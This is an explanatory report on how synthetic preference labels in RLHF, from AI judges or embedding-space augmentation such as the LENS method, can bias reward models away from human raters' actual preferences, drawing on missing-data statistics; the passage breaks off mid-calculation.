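# When synthetic preference data creates values that no rater expressed

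## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and what statistics says about filled-in data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A program fits a function, called the reward model, to many such choices. The reward model can then score any response, and the language model trains to write responses that score highly. The reward model's scores take the place of the raters' judgments, and the raters never see most of the responses it scores.

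Human comparisons cost money and are slow to collect, and training recipes now need more comparisons than they used to. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, fitted its reward model on about 33,000 prompts, whereas Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. At that scale, developers turn to machine-generated labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two kinds of data. Its human data include Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. For its synthetic data, one language model wrote the responses and a second, larger one judged which was better.

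Human and synthetic preference data have the same format, with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response in each row. A label is human if a person made the comparison it records, and synthetic otherwise.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recounts, its original use was in matching players in games: each player has a hidden strength, and the results of many games reveal it. For language models the players are responses. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

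$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the option with the higher reward is chosen, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance.

Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the program computes the log-loss, $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, and it adjusts the network to reduce the average. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when the rejected one scores 2 higher. For a single label, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows, so only labels that go the other way limit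 the gap. When a share $p$ of the labels on some kind of pair favours one side, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals $p$, which puts the gap at $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The reward gap is therefore the choice rate in the training file expressed as log-odds, regardless of who made the choices.

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the differences between those scores nor the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof and recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs, and by the behaviour of the language model trained on it, because a raw score does not measure absolute quality.

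Because of the free constant, filled-in comparisons also have unexpected influence. Suppose people have compared responses A and B to a prompt, and C and D, but never a member of the first pair with a member of the second. If each response had its own separate score, the human labels would give no information about how the two pairs compare, and one synthetic comparison of B with C would decide it. A neural reward model is more constrained because it computes scores from features of the text, so labels on one prompt affect the scores on all the others. This sharing lets the model work with a dataset that, as Sun stresses, contains only a few of the possible comparisons. It also spreads any bias in the synthetic labels to prompts that have no synthetic labels.

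*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model: preferences are transitive, a single number for each response determines them, only the difference between the numbers matters, and choices on different pairs are independent and don't depend on the annotator. In practice, all four often fail. The last matters most for synthetic data, because labels from one AI judge, a language model asked which of two responses is better, share whatever leaning the judge has. If that judge supplies 9,000 labels, the loss still treats them like the choices of 9,000 separate people.

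The reward is an estimate of what this report calls the target preference, the probability that a rater drawn from a named population would prefer one given response to another. This definition builds on the usual abstraction, described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), in which there is a stable probability that one response to a given prompt beats another, and disagreement among raters is noise around it. The population must be named because crowdworkers, physicians and a product's paying users may choose differently. Human labels are an imperfect record of the target preference because some raters record a choice where they hold no preference, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

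### Imputing a label, altering a pair

Synthetic preference data come from two operations that statisticians distinguish, imputation and augmentation. Imputation fills in a missing value from a model of the data. Here the missing value is the label on a pair of existing responses that nobody judged, and an AI judge or some rule supplies it. Augmentation makes a new training example by altering a pair that somebody did judge, and keeps or adjusts the original label.

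Terminology varies between fields. In *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) use "data augmentation" to mean drawing whole new records from a generative model and adding them to the real ones. They treat completing partly missing records as a separate purpose. Some pipelines do both, generating new responses and then labelling them. The distinction still matters because each operation needs its own assumption about people.

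### Why a label is missing

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, treat unjudged pairs as a missing-data problem. They aim to rank language models on leaderboards, but the same approach applies to rewards. Every possible comparison has a preference label, and an indicator records whether anybody collected it. We want the choice rate over all pairs of a kind, but we observe it only for the judged ones. The two rates are equal under two conditions. The first, positivity, is that every kind of pair has some chance of reaching a rater. The second concerns why labels are missing.

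In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin made that reason central to the subject. Textbook accounts such as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credit his 1976 paper with three mechanisms, although *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that the first mechanism does not appear in the paper. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) gives compact definitions. We write $r$ for the pattern of what is missing and $v$ for all the variables, seen and unseen.

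Values are missing completely at random when $f(r \mid v) = f(r)$, meaning that the pattern of missing values does not depend on the data. A laboratory with 10,000 pairs and money for 1,000 human labels meets this condition if it picks the 1,000 pairs at random. The choice rate in those pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the rate in the rest.

Values are missing at random when $f(r_i \mid v_i) = f(r_i \mid v_i^{O})$, where $v_i^{O}$ is the part of case $i$ that was observed. The name is misleading because which values are missing may depend heavily on the observed data. Suppose that half the pairs concern code and half concern chat, that raters prefer the longer response 70% of the time for code and 40% for chat, and that the laboratory sends raters 80% of the code pairs but only 10% of the chat pairs. The longer response then wins 67% of the time among judged pairs, but the true figure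 over all pairs is 55%. Because the record shows which pairs are code, an imputer can recover the 55% figure by filling in the missing judgments for each type at that type's observed rate.

In all other cases, data are missing not at random, which means that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for what the record contains. Suppose raters split evenly between a blunt and a diplomatic answer to a divisive political question, but half of those who prefer the blunt answer press "skip" because they would rather not admit it. The blunt answer then wins a third of the recorded choices, and an imputer working from these will give it a third of the skipped ones too, although everyone who skipped preferred it. The fitted reward difference between the blunt and diplomatic answers is −0.69, whereas the raters' even split implies 0, and the error can't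 be detected from the file alone.

In general, no analysis of the observed data can establish that values are missing at random, as both *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion* and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) note. The condition is still useful in practice because, as the latter work explains, it is the weakest simple one under which an analyst can ignore the process behind the gaps and still draw correct conclusions. Developers have an advantage over people who run surveys because they decide which pairs to send out. If they choose the pairs at random, the condition holds by design, provided that the raters answer. People who download the finished dataset are worse off because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, detailed logs of how tasks reached raters are often absent. Positivity can also fail. If a new model writes in a format that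 no rater has seen, there are no judged pairs of that kind to impute from, so the label is an extrapolation.

### Imputed labels are not observations

Rubin's procedure for filling gaps without deceiving oneself is multiple imputation. Fit a model to the human labels. Draw one plausible set of parameters for it, allowing for how little data there was to fit them, and use that version of the model to draw a label for every unjudged pair. Fit the reward to the completed file and note the quantity of interest, for instance the reward gap between long and short responses. Then go back, draw fresh parameters and repeat, $m$ times in all. The final estimate is the average of the $m$ results, and its variance is

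$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B.$$

$W$ is the average of the variances computed from each completed file as if all its labels were real. $B$ is the variance between the $m$ estimates. The term $1/m$ corrects for the limited number of repetitions.

Suppose 1,000 human labels split evenly between longer and shorter responses, and another 9,000 pairs, chosen by lottery, were left unjudged. In a completed file of 10,000 labels, the calculated variance for the length gap is 1/(10,000 × 0.25), or 0.0004, which is a standard error of 0.02. Proper imputation also produces a $B$ of about 0.0036, because each round starts from a different guess at the raters' true choice rate. With many rounds, the rule gives a $T$ of 0.0040, a standard error of 0.063. The 1,000 human labels alone give the same variance, so the 9,000 imputed labels correctly add no information. A developer who filled them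 in once and treated the whole file as real would report a standard error of 0.02, and nominal 95% intervals built on it would contain the raters' true gap less than half the time.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove the general result in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If the synthetic data come from a distribution that depends only on the observed sample, then the sample and the synthetic data together carry as much Fisher information as the sample alone. This is because, given the sample, the probability of the synthetic data does not depend on the unknown quantity, so it is a constant factor in the likelihood and does not affect the derivative of the log-likelihood. For the same reason, resampling the same thousand records a million times cannot reduce a standard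 error.

The theorem covers labels generated from the existing human labels. An AI judge has learned from other text, possibly including other people's preferences, so its labels can add outside knowledge. Dale and colleagues suggest treating such data as prior knowledge from a third party, which the analyst must weight, and warn that naive choices of weight have no justification. The case for using the judge's labels then depends entirely on how its choices relate to the raters' choices.

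Experiments with other kinds of data show the same overconfidence. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) took 45,222 complete records as a population, so that the true effect of age on income was known, and used a neural network to generate synthetic samples. The estimates from these samples fell around the true value. But of 15 nominal 95% confidence intervals computed as though the synthetic records were real, only 8 contained that value, when about 14 should have. Abdel-Azim and colleagues add that pooling real and synthetic records on equal terms can bias the estimate as well as its interval. A reward model usually comes without an interval, but its training loss gives each synthetic label the same weight as a human one.

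The scatter in an AI judge's answers to a repeated question is not a proper estimate of $B$. Murray (2018) explains in *Multiple Imputation* that proper imputation requires $B$ to reflect uncertainty about the imputation model itself, which repeated draws from one fitted model leave out. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models, noting that repeated draws are not proper multiple imputation because their spread need not reflect the full uncertainty about the missing answers.

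*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) shows that a model's repeated answers can vary little even when they are wrong. Van Buuren had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer reading-comprehension questions ten times each while removing more and more of the passage. On the 148 questions that depended most on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% without it, yet the most common answer still made up 52% of the draws on average. The spread over all the different answers did widen as text was removed. But for 41 of the full set of 400 questions, the model without the passage gave essentially the same wrong answer every time, so $B$ would be near zero. The task was factual recall rather than preference, and the model is old, but a judge with a consistent bias would also show little variation in its answers.

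### When the imputer and the analyst assume different things

One model fills in the labels, and another, the reward model, is later fitted to the completed dataset. In 1994, Xiao-Li Meng coined the term "congeniality" for compatibility between the two. Bartlett and Hughes (2019) explain in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* that congeniality roughly depends on whether the two models make different assumptions about the data. Murray's stricter version requires a single Bayesian model that reproduces the analyst's estimate and variance when given complete data, and predicts the missing values just as the imputer did when given only the observed data.

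Most real analyses fail this test, but failing it is not always harmful. If the imputer's model is richer than the analyst's, the usual intervals are generally safe, though sometimes too wide. If it is poorer, there is no such guarantee. Suppose raters prefer the longer response 80% of the time for tutorials and 40% of the time for quick factual questions, with equal numbers of each. An imputer that ignores the type of question fills in 60% everywhere, which is correct on average. If nine in ten labels are imputed, the data show 62% for tutorials and 58% for factual questions, and the gap between the two on the reward scale shrinks from 1.79 to 0.17. A reward model that could have learned that people want brevity for quick questions will now hardly learn it. The imputation has biased the estimate itself rather than misstated its precision. Murray, whose experience matches that of the statistician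 Jerome Reiter, thinks such bias is the more frequent cause of badly wrong intervals.

An imputer's and an analyst's assumptions can be compatible and still be false. For example, both may believe that raters love long answers when the raters do not.

### Altering a pair that people did judge

Augmentation makes a different demand. If $g$ is the alteration, then for raters in the target population

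$$P(g(y_1) \succ g(y_2) \mid x) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The alteration must not change the target preference. Swapping the order of the two responses, and moving the label with them, meets this condition by definition, because the target preference doesn't depend on where the responses appear on the screen. Correcting the same misspelt name in both responses very probably meets it too. Cutting both responses to their first hundred words may well not, because the cut could remove the sentence that made the rater prefer one of them.

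In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) show that averaging over transformed copies of the data reduces the variance of an estimate if the family of transformations leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes unchanged. For example, a rotated photograph must be as likely to show a bird as the original. If the transformations change the distribution a little, averaging still reduces variance but introduces bias. Whether the reduction in variance outweighs the bias depends on how much the copies vary and how far their distribution is from the original.

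Chen and colleagues show that augmentation can improve on the Fisher information of the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate. This is consistent with the theorem that synthetic data add no information, because the gain comes from the invariance, a fact about the world that the ordinary estimate did not use. Dale and colleagues accept rotated images for the same reason, since the rotation can be justified before seeing the data. That is easy for photographs because everyone knows that a rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. With preferences, "people do not mind this change" is a claim about people that has to be checked.

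Vicinal risk minimisation is a looser relative of augmentation. Chapelle and colleagues introduced it in 2000, as *mixup* (2017) recounts. The learner replaces each training example with a distribution over its neighbourhood and minimises the average loss there. Ordinary training uses only the isolated examples, which leave the space between them empty, as *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) observes. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) notes that using a Gaussian neighbourhood amounts to adding random noise to the input and keeping the label. Chen and colleagues distinguish such smoothing from strict invariance, because adding noise always changes a distribution. For preference data, the width of the neighbourhood is therefore a guess about how much a response can change before people's preferences change.

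### A taste for length that no rater has

Suppose raters are indifferent to length, so they pick the longer of two otherwise equally good responses half the time. A developer has 1,000 of their labels and adds 9,000 from an AI judge that picks the longer response 70% of the time. The pooled labels favor the longer response in 500 + 6,300 = 6,800 of 10,000 comparisons, or 68%. The fitted reward gap for length is therefore ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, while the raters' own gap is ln(0.50/0.50), or 0.

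| Labels in the file | Share choosing the longer response | Fitted reward gap | 95% interval if all labels count as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0.50 | 0 | −0.12 to 0.12 |
| 1,000 human and 9,000 judge | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 human and 99,000 judge | 0.698 | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.85 |

Adding more judge labels gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. As the judge's share grows, the estimated gap approaches the judge's own, ln(0.70/0.30) or about 0.85, and the interval around it shrinks. With 9,000 judge labels in the file, the developer would need 27,000 human labels to bring the pooled rate down to 0.55, and a gap of 0.20 would still remain. A routine accuracy check doesn't help if the test pairs come from the same pool, because a reward model that always favours the longer response agrees with 68% of the pooled labels but only 50% of the raters'.

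Sun argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for later training to work, whatever the size of the gaps between their scores. This argument would cover synthetic labels that only exaggerate a preference people had. Here, though, the correct ranking is a tie, so any gap is an error.

Researchers have measured length biases as strong as that of a 70% judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models on 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter, so a 70–30 split would score +0.40. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter text, at −0.12. The bias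 therefore depends on the judge, and newer models may differ. When the shorter response was a truncated version that had lost content, all five models preferred the longer one, in 88% to 100% of cases.

Formatting influenced the judges more than length did. On 30 pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If ties are ignored, these rates correspond to a reward gap of about 0.3 for the annotators and 1.0 to 3.5 for those four judges. With only two annotators and 30 pairs, 57% can't be distinguished from an even split, but the difference between 57% and 97% is far too large to be due to chance.

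The argument depends on those human choices. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer response when the lengths differed enough, but noted that this alone did not prove bias, since the longer responses might have been better. It therefore used human evaluations as its baseline. In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), people also leaned towards longer responses, slightly more than language models did. If the raters in the worked example had also picked the longer response 70% of the time, the judge's 9,000 labels would have been accurate and a gap of 0.85 would have reflected the raters' own preference.

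A labeller's bias can affect the text that a trained model writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained one model on preferences from GPT-4o and another on preferences assigned by a simple rule based on the size of the model behind each response. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. Changing the labeller therefore changed the length, but neither set of labels came from people, so we can't tell from this result which length people wanted.

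The gap of 0.75 in the example is a manufactured preference, meaning a reward difference that the trained model has because of synthetic labels and that human labels on the same pairs would not support. Both conditions are necessary. If the gap came from an unlucky draw of raters, it would be ordinary sampling error, and if the raters shared the judge's taste, it would be a correct estimate obtained at lower cost. Checking the second condition requires some pairs with both human and synthetic labels, which the pooled file does not contain.

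Any method of producing synthetic labels therefore needs a target, which is the preference of some group of people, and an assumption that links the synthetic labels to that preference. In the example, the target is the preference of the population from which the 1,000 raters came, and the assumption is that the judge picks the longer response as often as the raters do. That assumption is wrong by 20 percentage points, and a hundred human labels on the pairs the judge labeled would very probably have revealed the error.

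## Perturbing judged responses in embedding space: the LENS method and its results

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, augment judged pairs without writing new text. Their method, LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis), alters the numbers a language model uses to represent a response. They aim to capture the preferences of the people who labelled the original pairs, and assume that a slightly altered winner would still beat a slightly altered loser.

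### From one judged pair to several

When a language model reads a prompt and a response, its last layer produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises the text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model used in the main tests, the list has 4,096 numbers. Responses with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings. LENS computes the embeddings of both responses in each judged pair, then works only with those numbers.

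The next step is to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two small neural networks. The encoder compresses an embedding into a code of 16 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the embedding from the code. In an ordinary autoencoder each embedding has one code. Here the encoder outputs a bell curve of codes, with a mean and a variance for each of the 16 numbers, and the decoder has to work from a random draw. It therefore learns to turn a whole neighbourhood of codes into plausible embeddings. For an embedding $e$ with reconstruction $\hat e$, the loss is

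$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(e) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}(e,\hat e) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid e)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises curves $q(z \mid e)$ that stray from a standard normal distribution, which keeps the codes close together instead of scattered with gaps.

LENS adds a term that pushes the two responses in a pair apart. It measures the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between the preferred response's curve and the rejected one's, which is roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one curve into the other. Training then minimises

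$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(e_i^+) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(e_i^-) - \gamma\, W_2\big(q(z \mid e_i^+),\, q(z \mid e_i^-)\big)\Big],$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$, so a larger distance lowers the loss. The encoder also has two output layers, one for preferred responses and one for rejected ones. It therefore receives the human label as well as the embedding.

To make synthetic data, LENS adds Gaussian noise to each response's code several times, keeps the noisy codes that are most likely under the encoder's Gaussian distribution, and decodes them into new embeddings. Each new embedding keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the original response. A two-layer reward network then trains on both the real and synthetic pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

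LENS creates each synthetic embedding by slightly perturbing a single judged response, whereas mixup would blend two. This is a form of vicinal risk minimisation, with the neighbourhood defined in the 16-dimensional space of codes. A decoded embedding has no text, so no rater could read a synthetic pair and confirm its label.

### What the experiments found

Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 human-labelled pairs from either HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, or TL;DR, OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. To test a reward network, they generated 16 responses to each test prompt with the base model and used the network to pick one. A separate model from the Skywork series, called the gold reward model, then scored that response as a stand-in for human evaluation. The table gives average gold scores, and 8× means that the real and synthetic pairs together total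 eight times the original data.

| Source of the extra pairs | HH-RLHF, none added | 2× | 4× | 8× | TL;DR, none added | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, whole model fine-tuned | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, small reward network | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
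| Gaussian sampling, no autoencoder | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

LENS's gain on HH-RLHF is 0.77. On the gold model's scale, a gap of that size between two responses to the same prompt corresponds to a 68% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. LENS's lead of 0.27 over the best text-based method corresponds to a 57% chance. The LENS figures are averages over three runs, with a reported spread of 0.12 at 8×.

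In the text-based method, the base model wrote new responses and a reward model chose the best and worst as a pair. This was a strong baseline because the reward model was trained on over 100,000 human comparisons, about a hundred times as many as the 1,000 seeds. Methods in which the language model labelled its own responses scored even lower. LENS also produced the 8× data in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, because its autoencoder has half a million parameters and the text generator has 8 billion.

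With 4× augmentation, LENS outperformed generating new text for all six base models tested. For Gemma-2B, the smallest, LENS raised the gold score from 0.29 to 0.64, while new text raised it to 0.55. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest, LENS raised the score from 1.27 to 2.05, while new text raised it to 1.74. LENS did not replace human labels, since 4× augmentation of only 100 seed pairs improved the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 human-labelled pairs without augmentation reached 1.43.

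The table's last row shows how much harm synthetic pairs can do. When embeddings were drawn from a normal distribution, without the autoencoder, the score fell with every increase in synthetic data. At 8× it was 0.94, well below the 1.43 of a network trained on the human labels alone. The dataset still contained those labels, but bad synthetic pairs outnumbered them seven to one.

### Noise, separation and the label

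Tao and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on HH-RLHF at 4×. The amount of noise had the most obvious effect. The score was 1.96 with the chosen variance of 0.01, but 1.63 with 0.001 and 1.51 with 1.0. In 16 dimensions, noise with a variance of 0.01 moves a code by about 0.4, and noise with a variance of 1.0 moves it by about 4. Two codes drawn at random from a standard normal distribution are only about 5.7 apart. The largest noise level therefore turns most copies into something close to an unrelated response, so it is unsurprising that little of the benefit remained.

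The width of the noise actually used is uncertain. One appendix passage gives 0.01 as the variance, and another gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the noise a tenth as wide. A standard deviation of 0.01 is a variance of 0.0001, which is below the level that scored only 1.63. The example command in the README for the released code, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, also sets the standard deviation to 0.01.

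The autoencoder's regularisation can also undo the benefit. The score was 1.96 with $\beta$ at 1.0, 1.48 at 0.1, and 1.23 at 5.0, which is lower than with no augmentation. The reported configuration is the one that scored best in these ablations, using the same gold model as the headline results, so those results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

Raising the separation term's weight from 0 to 0.1 improved the gold score, but weights of 0.5 and 1.0 reduced it. Tao and colleagues suspect that strong separation makes winners and losers so easy to tell apart that the reward network has little to learn from the synthetic pairs.

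The two output layers matter more than they appear to. When preferred and rejected responses shared every parameter, so that the encoder no longer received the label, the score fell from 1.96 to 1.47, close to the 1.43 the network scored without any synthetic data. Nearly all the gain at 4× therefore depends on the encoder receiving the label that marks which response was preferred. Entirely separate autoencoders for preferred and rejected responses did worse still, scoring 1.35.

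One explanation is that the labels shape the synthetic embeddings themselves. A code of sixteen numbers cannot hold everything in the original 4,096, so the decoder fills in the rest with whatever was typical of training embeddings with similar codes. If training has grouped the winners in one region and the losers in another, the decoder will give a copy of a winner some features typical of winners, whether or not the original had them. If the rater had chosen the other response, the two texts would have swapped regions.

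Suppose that raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and that synthetic copies of each winner drift towards the typical winner, which is long. If the drift reverses the length difference in a quarter of the pairs where the shorter response won, the longer response will win in 70% of the synthetic pairs. The fitted gap for length would then rise from 0.41 to 0.85, although no rater had changed their mind. Tao and colleagues did not measure such a drift, and the reconstruction loss works against it. Some drift may even be useful, because a single rater's click is noisier than the average taste of many raters. But the gap would then reflect how strongly the autoencoder separates chosen from rejected responses, as well as how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

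### Which winner meets which loser

The synthetic embeddings still need to be paired. If $\mathcal{E}^+$ and $\mathcal{E}^-$ are the preferred and rejected originals, and the subscript marks their copies, the paper defines the augmented data as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{aug}} = \{(\tilde e^+, \tilde e^-) \mid \tilde e^+ \in \mathcal{E}^+ \cup \mathcal{E}^+_{\text{synth}},\ \tilde e^- \in \mathcal{E}^- \cup \mathcal{E}^-_{\text{synth}}\}.$$

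This definition doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Read literally, it pairs every preferred response with every rejected response in the dataset. With 1,000 prompts, only one pair in a thousand would then contain two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the responses to prompt A have utilities 1 and 0, and those to prompt B have utilities 5 and 4. Raters compare responses within each prompt and correctly choose 1 over 0 and 5 over 4. The literal rule adds two comparisons between the prompts. It correctly labels 5 as better than 0, but wrongly labels 1 as better than 4. A Bradley-Terry rater would choose 1 over 4 less than 5% of the time.

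Such a label is an imputation rather than an augmentation, and it assumes that any response preferred for one prompt is better than any response rejected for another. If raters make no mistakes and all prompts attract responses of similar quality, this assumption fails only when both responses to the winner's prompt are worse than both responses to the loser's prompt, which happens in one case in six. The error rate approaches one half as prompts differ more in the quality of their responses.

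Whether the errors do damage depends on how the reward model computes its scores. If each response had a separate score, fitting the four labels would give 1 the same score as 5 and 0 the same score as 4, since each winner has beaten both losers. The order within each prompt would still be right, and the difference in scores between prompts doesn't matter. But a neural network computes scores from features that responses share. Suppose it uses a single feature equal to the response's utility. Training on the two human labels alone would increase the feature's weight without limit, but with all four labels the best weight is about 0.24, which gives 5 only a 56% chance of beating 4.

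The responses keep the same order in this example, so picking the best of 16 would not reveal the problem. With several features, the order can change. Cross-prompt labels shrink the weight on features that vary greatly from prompt to prompt, such as technical detail, more than the weight on features that vary little, such as a polite opening. A reward model could then score a polite response above a detailed one even when the raters' own comparisons implied the opposite.

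Sun found that reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons outperformed those trained on ordinary ones, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. But in those experiments a gold reward model acted as the annotator, comparing the two responses, and it would usually have chosen 4 over 1. Another of Sun's results supports the literal rule more. A classifier that treats all winners as one class and all losers as another learns each response's chance of beating a random opponent. Such classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Pooling winners across prompts might therefore contribute to LENS's gain.

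The paper and the code's README don't make clear whether LENS pairs responses across prompts in practice. Taken literally, the rule would produce 4 million pairs from one copy of each response, but the experiments use 2,000 to 8,000, and the theoretical analysis also counts a small multiple of the original data. Restricting pairs to the same prompt doesn't exactly reproduce the reported sizes either, because one copy of each response gives four times the original data and two give nine times. The README lists a step that generates "noisy sample pairs" but doesn't specify whether both responses must come from the same prompt.

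### What a gold reward model can measure

No person judged the synthetic pairs or the final outputs in these experiments. Tao and colleagues checked the synthetic labels with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, which they treated as the best possible reward model. By its scores, 93.9% of synthetic pairs kept the original order, and the average reward gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.64. They present this as support for a theorem that limits how far the gap can fall.

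The figures suggest that most copies are still ranked correctly relative to their partners. But the original pairs came from the training set, so the reward model had probably seen them with their labels, which would inflate the original gap. The average also does not show which pairs make up the 6.1% that were reversed. These reversals may matter little if they are concentrated among pairs on which people are nearly evenly split, but if they are concentrated on one kind of prompt, the reward network could learn the wrong preference there.

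The final scores depend on the Skywork model, so the origin of its labels matters. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 training pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 59,539, or 73%. The paper lists GPT-4 as the annotator of 8,504 pairs and humans as the annotators of the remaining 13,930. But almost half of those 13,930 come from a safety dataset in which a rule decided the winner, which was the refusal for harmful prompts and the compliant response for benign ones. For the other 7,221, people rated responses for helpfulness and the higher-rated response counted as preferred, so human ratings of response quality determined at most 9% of the labels.

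The listed sources of the gold model's training data include neither HH-RLHF nor TL;DR. This is an advantage in that the model had not simply memorised the labels that LENS tries to extend, but it also means that nothing ties its scores to the raters of those datasets in particular. Half of the pairs labelled by ArmoRM concern mathematics, and their listed task categories do not include summarisation.

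ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in its ratings and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores before deciding which pairs to keep. This changed which pairs they kept, but not the winner within any pair.

*Skywork-Reward* describes two models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama 3.1, and Tao and colleagues do not specify which they used as the gold model. If they used the Llama model, it came from the same family as the reward network it evaluated, and the two may share blind spots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the successor series, and its conference version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, attributes the brittleness of reward models mainly to preference data that are narrow, synthetically labelled or poorly checked.

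A higher gold score shows that the augmented network picks responses that a second model also ranks highly. This is evidence about raters to the extent that the second model ranks responses as they would. The gold score can expose gross failures, such as the collapse under Gaussian sampling, because almost any evaluator will score incoherent text badly. A smaller gain, such as the improvement of 0.77, is ambiguous if the gold reward is the raters' reward plus a bias, because it could come from better responses, a closer fit to the bias, or both.

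In one example from the paper, a Reddit user asked whether a rule about the number of tenants per bedroom was law in Portland. The augmented network picked a summary that left out Portland and ended with the stray words "Stuff to do." The network trained on human labels alone picked a rambling summary that named the city. The gold score was −0.8 for the summary without Portland and −2.3 for the other. Both are poor, and it isn't obvious that a person would agree with the ranking.

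Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on the responses that the reward models selected. GPT-4 preferred the output of the model trained on LENS's selections 61% of the time, against 39% for the text-based method. GPT-4 provides a second evaluation, but it is another AI judge, and an earlier version had strongly favoured longer text.

Held-out human choices enter the paper only in an appendix. To estimate constants for a second theorem, Tao and colleagues computed the log-loss of their reward networks on 10,000 HH-RLHF test pairs, as an excess over the network trained on 100,000 pairs. They report the constants of the fitted curves but not the losses themselves. For 1,000 seed pairs, the curves imply an excess loss of

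$$0.24\sqrt{\tfrac{4099}{1000}} \approx 0.49 \ \text{ without augmentation,} \qquad 0.24\sqrt{\tfrac{4099}{2000}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(5.63)(1000^{-0.26}) \approx 0.81 \ \text{ at } 2\times.$$

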